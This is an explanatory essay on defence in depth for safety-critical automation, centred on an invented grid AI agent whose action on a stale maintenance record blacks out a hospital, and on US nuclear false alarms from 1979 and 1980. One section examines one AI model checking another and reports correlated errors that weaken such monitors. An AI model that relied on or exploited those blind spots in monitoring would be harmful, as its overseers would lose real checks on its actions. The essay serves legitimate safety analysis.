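# Layered human control of high-stakes automated systems and the responsibility of those who deploy them

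## Automated systems that can do great harm, and who builds, deploys and runs them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include an airliner's flight controls, a nuclear reactor's shutdown circuits, the pumps that dose chlorine into drinking water, the power grid and the command system for nuclear weapons. Computers now do part of the work in all of them. Engineers use the term operational technology for computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as valves, breakers and turbines, as opposed to office computers.

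Power cuts rarely hurt people directly, but they can cause harm by stopping ventilators, water pumps or traffic lights. The definition of a "serious incident" in the EU's 2024 AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes deaths as well as serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure.

Whether software is safety-critical depends on what it can affect. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, contrasts two uses of AI inside one electricity company. One is autonomous protection, where equipment cuts off a faulty part of the grid by itself, and the other is writing energy reports for customers. The company can automate the reports freely because a mistake in one does little harm. A protection error can black out a town, so the researchers want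 a fallback and a way to run things by hand. Because any single part can fail, designers put several independent safeguards between a fault and a disaster, a principle they call defence in depth.

### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

An overcurrent relay protects a power line from carrying too much current. An engineer sets it to, say, 600 amperes. When the current stays above that figure for a set time, the relay signals a circuit breaker, a switch that can interrupt the line's full current, to open. The relay responds only to the size and duration of the current, regardless of the weather, the time of day or who the line serves. A technician can feed in test currents and confirm that the breaker opens at 601 amperes and stays closed at 599. The setting can still be a bad one. If it is too low, the relay will cut off a healthy line on a cold evening when everyone has the heating on.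 It will do so whenever the same conditions recur, and anyone who reads the setting can see why.

In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Herbosch compares programs of this "if X, then Y" kind to a vending machine, which dispenses a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), much industrial automation works this way, including some of the dedicated systems that shut a plant down in an emergency. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote this guidance, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

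A learned model follows a rule produced by training rather than written out by a person. Its makers start with a set of past cases and a formula containing many adjustable numbers. For a forecast of electricity demand, each case might hold the temperature, the hour, the day of the week and the demand that followed. A training program adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs come close to the recorded answers. Herbosch's example is a spam filter, which derives its sorting rules from messages that people have already marked as spam or not. Engineers can measure how often such a model errs, but in a large one they usually cannot tell from the numbers why it gave a particular answer. Its accuracy can also decline as conditions move away from those in the training data.

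Grid companies have good uses for these models. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes some of its own in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). They improve its forecasts and give control-room staff recommendations when they have to decide quickly. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are also learned models. Their developers train them for a wide range of tasks and let other firms use them for particular purposes. CISA and its partners note that developers usually add some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

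A forecast moves no equipment. An AI agent is software that uses a model to choose actions and then carries them out. It works in a loop:

1. The software collects the current state of affairs (measurements, alarms, messages) and passes it to the model.
2. The model returns a next step, which might be a request for a calculation or a command to open a certain breaker.
3. The software carries out the step and passes the result back to the model, and the loop runs again until the task is done or the software reaches a limit.

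Whether a model only advises or is part of an agent that acts depends mostly on what the surrounding software can control. The same model gives advice while its output only goes to a screen, and becomes part of an agent once somebody gives that software access to the breakers.

Real products mix these approaches. GridMind, a research system from Argonne National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, uses a language model to plan and explain, while conventional, tested software produces every figure and recommendation. Argonne ran it on standard grid models with several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and got consistently correct results. These results are encouraging about the design, but Argonne was testing its own system, and on grid models rather than in a real control room, where a sensor might be broken.

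Engineers use the Purdue model to sort the equipment of an industrial site into levels, from sensors and motors at level 0, through local controllers and control-room systems, to the business network at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partners typically place predictive machine-learning models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. A language-model agent that switches breakers works at the level of the control-room systems, below the business network.

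### Developer, integrator, deployer, operator

Four parties build, deploy and run a high-stakes automated system. The developer builds the AI model or system. The integrator builds a developer's model into a product or control system for a particular use. The deployer is the organisation that decides to use the system in its own work and sets the conditions of use. The operator is the person at the controls.

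*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's transmission grid. Open Access Technology International is working with CAISO to apply large language models to coordinating planned maintenance. In this chain, whoever trained the models is the developer, Open Access Technology International is the integrator, CAISO is the deployer, and the people in its control centre are the operators.

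Each of these parties controls something the others do not. The developer chooses the training data and the tests, but has probably never seen a diagram of the grid. The integrator decides what information reaches the model and which of its commands the software will accept. The deployer decides which of those commands need a person's approval and how many people work in the control room at night. The operator can act only in the minutes these earlier decisions leave.

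CISA and its partners therefore want infrastructure companies to agree on these duties with their suppliers in advance, and to negotiate contracts that let the companies switch off AI features. Large companies may manage that, but Stewart and colleagues found that small utilities often lack the bargaining power to make a vendor change anything, and that many will adopt the tools anyway for fear of missing the savings. These utilities formally set the conditions of use but have little control over them in practice.

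One organization can hold several roles. A utility can build its own AI, buy a model, buy a tool that contains one, or install a device with one built in, such as a smart meter, and the division of roles differs in each case. A company that builds everything itself is developer, integrator and deployer at once. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so a company can also become a deployer through a routine equipment purchase. Dairyland Power Cooperative, a US electricity cooperative, holds several roles. It launched its own generative AI platform, VoltWrite, now sells it as a service to other rural cooperatives, and links it to glasses worn by inspectors in the field.

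Under *Recital 83*, one of the AI Act's explanatory notes, a body that acts in more than one role must meet the duties of each. The Act's main role, "provider", is broader than "developer". It includes anyone who has a system developed and then puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A grid company that pays a contractor to write an agent and starts using it under its own name is thus both a provider and a deployer, though its staff wrote no code. An integrator that builds somebody else's model into a system is a "downstream provider" under the Act.

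The word "operator" has different meanings in this field. In the AI Act it covers six kinds of actor: providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the collective term lets lawmakers write common provisions for all six and still give each its own duties. The list does not include the person at the controls. The German chamber of commerce DIHK, writing about the same Act in English, uses "operator" for the user of an AI system, whom the Act calls the deployer.

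AI companies use the word "operator" in their own way. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses it for the companies and individuals who access the model through its programming interface, typically to build products. Operators take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms by accepting Anthropic's usage policies. If an integrator built a grid agent on Claude, the integrator would be the "operator" and the woman in the control room would probably be a "user".

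Electricity rules use the word "operator" for both companies and people. OpenEI's *Definition* describes a "Transmission Operator" as the entity responsible for the reliability of its local transmission system. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's large grids. Its *Project 2010-16 Definition of System Operator* describes a "System Operator" as a member of staff who works for such an entity in real time. A single clause of NERC's *Proposed Standard PER-005-2* uses both senses, describing a "Generator Operator" (a company) whose dispatchers send instructions to "plant operators" (people). "The operator is liable" can therefore refer to a software firm, a utility or a shift worker.

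### A night on the grid

Suppose a regional grid company buys an AI agent from an integrator, which built it on a developer's general model. The agent uses live measurements, alarms and maintenance records to work out switching actions, meaning which breakers to open or close so that no line or transformer is overloaded. The company can put a human in the loop, which means the agent proposes each action and waits for the control-room operator to approve it. Alternatively, it can put a human on the loop, which means the agent acts by itself while the operator watches and can stop it.

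One night a transformer begins to overheat. The maintenance record shows that both cables feeding the district it supplies are in service, but a crew took the second one out that afternoon and nobody updated the record. By that record, opening the breaker on the first cable would shift the district's load onto the second. The agent selects that step, the breaker opens, and the whole district loses power, including its hospital. The hospital's emergency generator starts late and patients are harmed. The step would look sensible to an operator who had to approve it, because the operator's screen draws on the same record. If the agent is acting alone, the breaker opens before the operator finishes reading the message.

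The company is invented, but much of its equipment is on sale or under development. Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, describes an "agentic AI grid operator assistant" that takes in live data from a grid's control systems and needs about twelve months from kick-off to full rollout. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Utilities are more cautious. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) found them using AI for jobs such as forecasting demand and ranking maintenance work, with uneven or unauditable outputs holding back broader use. The invented company goes further than these utilities by letting its agent control the breakers.

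The overcurrent relays could not protect the hospital from the wrong step, because no cable was carrying too much current when the breaker opened. But a fixed interlock could have blocked any command that leaves a hospital without supply, the operator could have telephoned the crew, and the generator could have started on time. Together, these safeguards give less protection if one error, such as the stale record, can defeat several of them at once.

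The earlier decision to connect the agent at all can also be questioned. CISA and its partners say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The company could reply that it never asked for a safety decision, because relieving a hot transformer is routine switching and only what was at the end of the cable made it a matter of safety. It could add that doing without AI is also risky, since Stewart and colleagues think the mix of choices now driving grid demand is already more than people can process unaided.

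It is unclear who should answer for the harm. The developer sold a general model and knew nothing about this district. The integrator built the agent to work from the company's records, which were wrong. The company could not inspect the inner workings of the product it bought, and the operator had only seconds to respond, or a screen consistent with the machine's output. The facts may not settle the matter either. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. "Answer for" is also ambiguous, because one party could owe an explanation, another could have to pay and a third could deserve blame.

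## What makes a safeguard a separate layer

The grid company in the example might have counted an interlock, the control-room operator and the hospital's generator as three safeguards, although one stale record could defeat more than one of them. Engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries have dealt with this problem for decades, and much of their work on defence in depth is about deciding which safeguards to count.

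### Levels, layers and holes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out the nuclear version of the principle in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), which engineers usually call INSAG-10. It has five levels, and each comes into play when the one before it fails:

1. Prevent faults, through cautious design and good construction and operation.
2. Detect abnormal operation and correct it before it becomes an accident.
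3. Control the accidents that the designers planned for, with dedicated safety systems.
4. Limit accidents worse than the designers planned for, above all by keeping radioactive material inside the containment structure.
5. Protect people outside the plant after a large release, through sheltering, evacuation and control of food.

These levels are stages of an accident, and one level can contain several layers. On the grid, accurate maintenance records belong to level 1. The hospital's generator is closest to level 5, because it limits the harm a power cut does to patients but does nothing for the grid itself.

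The IAEA calls the independence of the levels a key element of defence in depth. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also knock out the equipment for dealing with it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several layers at once. Designers guard against it by duplicating equipment (redundancy), keeping the duplicates physically apart, and using different designs for the same job (diversity), so that one manufacturing or maintenance mistake does not affect them all. Sometimes no independent level is feasible. If a reactor's pressure vessel suddenly broke, little could make up for it, so designers rely on better materials, inspections and wide safety margins. The 1996 text is still the reference, and the agency's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), which covers small reactors, is an addendum to it.

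Chemical engineers use a method called layers of protection analysis, which examines one cause and one consequence at a time, such as a jammed valve and a burst tank. As the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) explains in *Overview of conditional modifiers*, they combine an estimate of how often the cause occurs with the probability that each layer fails and the severity of the result. The institute's *LOPA* counts a safeguard as a layer only if it prevents the consequence, is independent of the initiating event and of the other layers' components, and can be audited. The consultancy Primatech adds that a safeguard can qualify for one hazard but not another. For example, the grid company's overcurrent relays are a layer against overload but not against a wrong switching command.

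The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known picture of layered safeguards. Each barrier is a slice of Swiss cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random. That detail can mislead, because holes that move independently will rarely line up, whereas a common cause opens a hole in every slice at once.

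These approaches yield three tests for a layer:

- It works alone. It stops the accident even if every other safeguard has failed.
- Someone can check it, by testing it or inspecting it before anybody needs it.
- It does not share a cause of failure with the other layers, or with the fault it guards against.

The operator with the stale screen fails the third test. The interlock passes if it relies on current measured on the cables rather than on the maintenance record. The generator doesn't depend on the record, but it started late, and regular test runs might have revealed the delay.

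### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose three layers each fail 1 time in 100 when needed. If they are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million. This calculation is valid only if one layer's failure does not make the others more likely to fail.

The beta-factor model is a simple way to correct it. It divides each layer's probability of failure, p, into two parts. A share β (beta) comes from a cause that disables all the layers together, and the rest comes from causes peculiar to each layer. For n layers:

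P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If a tenth of failures have a common cause, β is 0.1. The first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the second is 0.009³, which is less than one in a million. The total is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the figure for independent layers. If the dangerous fault occurs once in ten years, a disaster happens on average once in 10,000 years instead of once in ten million.

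Nearly all of the remaining risk is in the first term, 0.001. A fourth layer with the same weakness would leave that term unchanged and reduce only the rest, which is already negligible. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 would lower the total to about 1 in 10,000. This is why engineers will pay extra for a backup pump from a different manufacturer, in a different room, instead of buying a second copy of the first pump.

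The formula treats the layers as equally reliable and assumes that a common cause always disables all of them, though a real one might disable only two of three. β is also hard to estimate, because these failures are rare and good data are scarce. The estimate does not help with causes nobody has thought of. If the grid company's engineers never asked where the operator's screen gets its data, their β will not account for the maintenance record. The IAEA lists common-cause effects and software reliability among the problems that are hard to assess with probabilities, and tells designers to limit them through the design itself.

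### Can extra safeguards make things worse?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more pessimistic view after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1999), he argues that two properties together make a major accident almost inevitable. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and staff cannot immediately see or understand. It has tight coupling when a change in one part quickly changes others, leaving little time to step in. When a system has both, small faults combine in unexpected ways and spread before anyone understands what is happening.

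In Perrow's view, adding a safeguard also adds a part that can interact with the rest of the system. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, retell one of the standard cases, the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow also points to Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. He concluded that nobody should build a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled if its accidents would be catastrophic.

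In a 2004 article about guards at nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan described three ways redundancy can backfire. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives everyday and engineering examples of them.

The first is common-cause failure, which Sagan calls common-mode error. A DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic lines, but they all ran through one part of the fuselage, and an accident that destroyed that part cut them all. Extra components can also create new dangers. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) discusses Sagan's example of a plane with four engines, which is less likely than one with two to lose all its power but more likely to have an engine fire that destroys the aircraft. Similarly, adding guards raises the chance of recruiting someone who works for the attackers.

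The second is shirking. People check less carefully when they know that others will check too. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that the reviewers missed the error partly because there were so many of them.

The third is overcompensation, where people take more risk because the system feels safer. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. The night before the fatal launch in 1986, engineers warned about the seals. According to a NASA report quoted in VICE's *How mistakes were made*, the final agreement was that if the primary ring did not seal, the secondary one would. Managers used the backup as a reason to accept damage to the first ring, although both sat in the same joint and were exposed to the same cold.

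Showing that these effects exist is easier than showing how large they are. Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation in which officials respond to every fall in security by hiring more guards. Common-mode error made this policy backfire, so that security rose but then fell before reaching the desired level. Shirking made the backfire worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode error. The simulation assumes that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, and part of the result follows from that assumption.

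*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows that the benefit of adding guards depends on how each one is assumed to affect the others. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six provides no protection. If each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force's effectiveness never falls to zero. No public data showed which assumption was right, so Bunn proposed testing them with exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. Larger forces also allow precautions that smaller ones do not, such as never leaving one person alone with a critical task.

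Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thinks that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls, and distinguishes cascading failures, where one part's failure brings down another, from failures with a common external cause. The two can need different remedies. A firewall between two engines may stop a fire from spreading, but it does nothing about contaminated fuel in both.

### The high-reliability reply

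Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karl Weick and their colleagues answered Perrow with case studies of aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, power grid management and firefighting teams. They found organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. According to Dulac and colleagues, this school attributes that record to four practices: leaders who give safety and performance equal weight and win agreement on both, a shared culture of reliability that lets people on the spot make decisions, learning from accidents and near misses, and plenty of redundancy.

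These cases are evidence against any claim that dangerous work must end in disaster, but less clearly against Perrow. Dulac and colleagues argue that the organisations were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Controllers divide the airspace into sectors, limit handovers between them and keep planes far enough apart that they can usually correct a mistake in time. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its flights in bad weather. La Porte and a co-author described these organisations as having "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. Perrow would predict safe operation under those conditions.

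This answer works less well for the power grid, where losing one line can overload others almost at once. Perrow's theory also gives no date by which the accident should have happened, and if a system that stays safe can always be judged loosely coupled afterward, no record of safe operation could refute the theory. A proper test would require classifying systems in advance and then comparing their accident rates.

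Dulac and colleagues reject Perrow's conclusion for a different reason. They argue that he treats redundancy as the only way to make a system safer, when designers can also replace a dangerous material, remove unneeded connections or fit an interlock, and these steps often make the system simpler. This seems the most useful point in the debate. The high-reliability cases and Perrow's theory both support loosening a system's connections before adding more safeguards. The grid company, for example, could deny the agent access to the hospital's breakers instead of buying another program to watch it.

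### One AI model checking another

Many companies now use one language model to check another's work, which is cheap. The grid company could do this by sending each switching plan to a second model before the breaker moves. Whether the second model adds a separate layer depends on how well it does in the cases where the first has gone wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models that judge the same false claims. If they wrongly accept such claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share that both accept is:

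p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models of the same family on one method, both accept about 2.9%. The checker then misses 29% of the first model's errors, even though it accepts only 5% of false claims overall.

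The measured correlations between models' errors are mostly well above zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. Such errors are harder to catch, because two different answers would at least show that one model was wrong. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated weaker models because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it made the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

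Larger panels help less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which a standard formula from survey statistics makes equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. These figures may overstate the problem, because Kohli counted answers as wrong when they differed from the majority view of 100 people, and such answers may be defensible on items where people disagree. But Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, also found that 32 judges were equivalent to only about two independent voters, using a similar measure of error.

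When mathematics problems have checkable answers, it is clear what counts as an error. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave such problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen explains the excess with a formula of the same form as the beta-factor model, in which all the models fail together on some problems and fail separately on the rest. Adding models reduces only the separate failures. The 5.2% represents just 17 problems, so the exact rate is uncertain.

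Question format also made a big difference. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that all the models got wrong, but when the same kind of question required a written answer, all of them failed on 10 of 79. A switching plan is more like a written answer than a multiple-choice one.

Buying the checker from another company helps only somewhat. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced the false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models' judgements, the figure was slightly higher across families than within them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using a checker from another family did not reduce shared errors. The gain was largest when the two stages' errors differed most, regardless of model family.

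Some results are more favourable. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops and found that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but that the panel still did better than any single judge. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that one group cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131 by taking a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program. A second model can therefore be worth having, but the evidence does not support multiplying the two error rates together as if the models were independent.

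None of these tests involved a power grid, so the company would have to measure shared errors on its own switching plans. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial way to do this without knowing the right answers. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept only the false statement, and those may be the majority. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends repeating any measurement of independence whenever a model is updated.

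Two models with unrelated errors would still have approved the step that cut off the hospital if both had read the same maintenance record. A current sensor on the second cable would have been a better layer against that fault than a second model, because it would have shown that the cable was carrying no current.

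## How nuclear command is layered, and what false alarms have shown

A second measurement, taken in a different way from the first, is also the main protection against a false warning of nuclear attack. Officers need this protection because nuclear weapons must always work when the country's leader orders their use and must never work otherwise, and these two demands conflict. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the first demand positive control and the second negative control.

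A safeguard that reduces the risk of an unauthorised launch usually raises the risk that a valid order will fail, and vice versa. Suppose one officer in 1,000 would fire a missile without an order, and one in 1,000 would fail to fire on a valid order. With a single officer at the controls, each kind of failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If a launch requires two officers who act independently, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to 1 in a million because both would have to be rogue, but a valid order fails about 2 times in 1,000 because either officer can block it. Planners make up the lost reliability elsewhere, for instance by sending the order over several kinds of radio link.

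### The US chain from sensor to launch

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described the warning half of the US chain after investigating a run of false alarms for the Senate. Hays describes the half that leads from the president to the weapons. Together they give six steps:

1. Sensors detect a launch. Satellites pick up the heat of the rocket motor soon after it ignites, and ground radars track the missile itself some minutes later. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. One from a nearby submarine can take much less.
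2. Officers at several command posts assess the warning by conference call. In 1980 duty officers held a "missile display conference" on any odd reading and a "threat assessment conference", with more senior commanders, on a possible threat. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.
3. The president decides. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase that holds the war plans and secure communications equipment.
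4. The president gives proof of identity with codes from a card, and the Pentagon's command centre sends out an encrypted order. Crews check it against sealed codes they already hold.
5. Two people must act to carry out the order (the two-person rule), and neither knows enough to do it alone.
6. Coded locks on the weapons, called permissive action links, stop anyone without the code from arming or launching them.

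The United States also separated the people who judge a warning from the people who operate the weapons. During the Cold War, NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, judged the warnings, and Strategic Air Command ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep the two jobs separate because both would have to be done at the same moment, under enormous pressure.

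The president's decision is the only step that doesn't require a second person's agreement, though advisers can argue and an officer can refuse a plainly illegal order. The codes on the card establish who is giving the order, and the crews' sealed codes establish that the message is genuine. Neither shows whether the order is wise or whether the president has understood the warning. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara assured an audience that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use these weapons.

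The usual defence of letting one person order a nuclear launch is lack of time, which applies to retaliation under attack but does little to justify letting that person start a nuclear war after a week's thought. If a submarine's missile is minutes away, a second person with a veto might be asleep, out of reach or dead. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, leaders would have only minutes in some scenarios and days or weeks in others.

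### Why one sensor is not enough

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent sensor will usually be wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. A warning system detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of days. One morning it sounds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the attack is real:

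P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.999) / (0.00001 × 0.999 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01

Over 100 million days, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would catch 999 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms on quiet days, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

If a second system has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, both alarms will sound for 998 of the 1,000 attacks, but both will sound falsely on the same day only about 100 times. When both sound, the chance of an attack is 998 / (998 + 100), or about 91%. If the first sounds but the second stays silent when it should have detected any missiles, the chance falls back to 1 in 100,000, where it stood before the first alarm.

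These figures are correct only if the two systems' false alarms are independent. If every fault that sets off one system also sets off the other, the second adds nothing, and the chance that an alarm means an attack stays at 1%. Even if only a tenth of false alarms come from a common cause, the beta-factor model gives about 10,000 false double alarms instead of 100, and a double alarm means an attack only 9% of the time.

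US designers therefore pair sensors that rely on different physics, which Hart and Goldwater call dual phenomenology. Something other than a rocket that sets off a satellite's heat sensor will not normally look like a missile on radar. On 3 October 1979, radar alone produced a false alarm, and the Pentagon rang William Odom, a colonel on the White House staff, at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. The radar had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

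The false-alarm rate in the calculation is close to the historical one. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told President Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, or a false alarm on about 0.1% of days. But the count depends on what qualifies as a false alarm. In 1979, duty officers held 78 conferences, more than one a week, about detections that might have been threats to North America.

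The 1 in 100,000 is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. In a crisis, the daily chance of attack might be 1 in 1,000, and a single alarm from the same sensor would then mean even odds of a real attack. Officers who had learned in peacetime to expect a malfunction would have much less reason to expect one.

### The test data of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), engineers were testing the computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation passed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later conceded that they could not reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the story is still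 usually told that way, but the Archive describes this account as misleading.

The defence secretary, Harold Brown, gave Carter a detailed account of the false alarm in a memorandum, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. In under six minutes, a threat assessment conference had judged the attack false. By then, NORAD had sent up ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane had taken off without him. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary who heard the story from Brzezinski, wrote that Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

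The barrier between test data and live data failed, but officers caught the false alarm by comparing the warning with data sent directly from the sensors to the command posts.

The documents are good, but they disagree on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any US nuclear force. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown was writing within two weeks and had his commanders' reports, but he also had reason to reassure the president. His account is also weakened by what he later told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980), which was that bombers had to raise their alert level on any missile warning, however unlikely it looked, because they no longer kept a standing patrol in the air and could be destroyed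 on the ground.

### The failed chip of 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and soon 200. Crews ran to their bombers and started the engines. The command called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch.

The fault was in a device that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to show that the lines were open, using the format of a real attack warning but with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A failed 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route, and NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending.

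Officers gave three reasons for disbelieving the warning. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Officers could check the sensors because the satellites and the radars watching for submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to all four main command posts. The other radars, including those that would track intercontinental missiles, reported only to NORAD, so the other posts had to get that data through the link that had failed.

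One safeguard, the threat assessment conference, added to the confusion. The Pentagon's duty officer called one mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference also signaled Pacific Command to ready its airborne command post, and that plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

The same device had shown thousands of missiles for six seconds on 28 May, and it caused another alert on 6 June. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that a software change made after the second incident had failed to catch the third. Hart and Goldwater add that engineers were running the system as it had been on 3 June to try to reproduce the error. NORAD then changed the format of the filler message, installed a screen showing what it transmitted, and added software to check messages from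 end to end. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft.

This false alarm is the best documented of them all, with a Senate investigation and memoranda written within days. Even so, the National Security Archive reports that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

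Brown concluded that people were an integral part of the warning system and that there was "no chance" of an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer data. The safe outcomes so far were too few to support the claim of "no chance". Brzezinski's seven false alarms and the five between October 1979 and June 1980 make twelve, all harmless. Even if each alarm had a 22% chance of leading to disaster, all twelve would end harmlessly about one time in 20. The true chance was surely far lower, but the evidence for that is the number of steps between an alarm and a launch, and how well those steps were separated.

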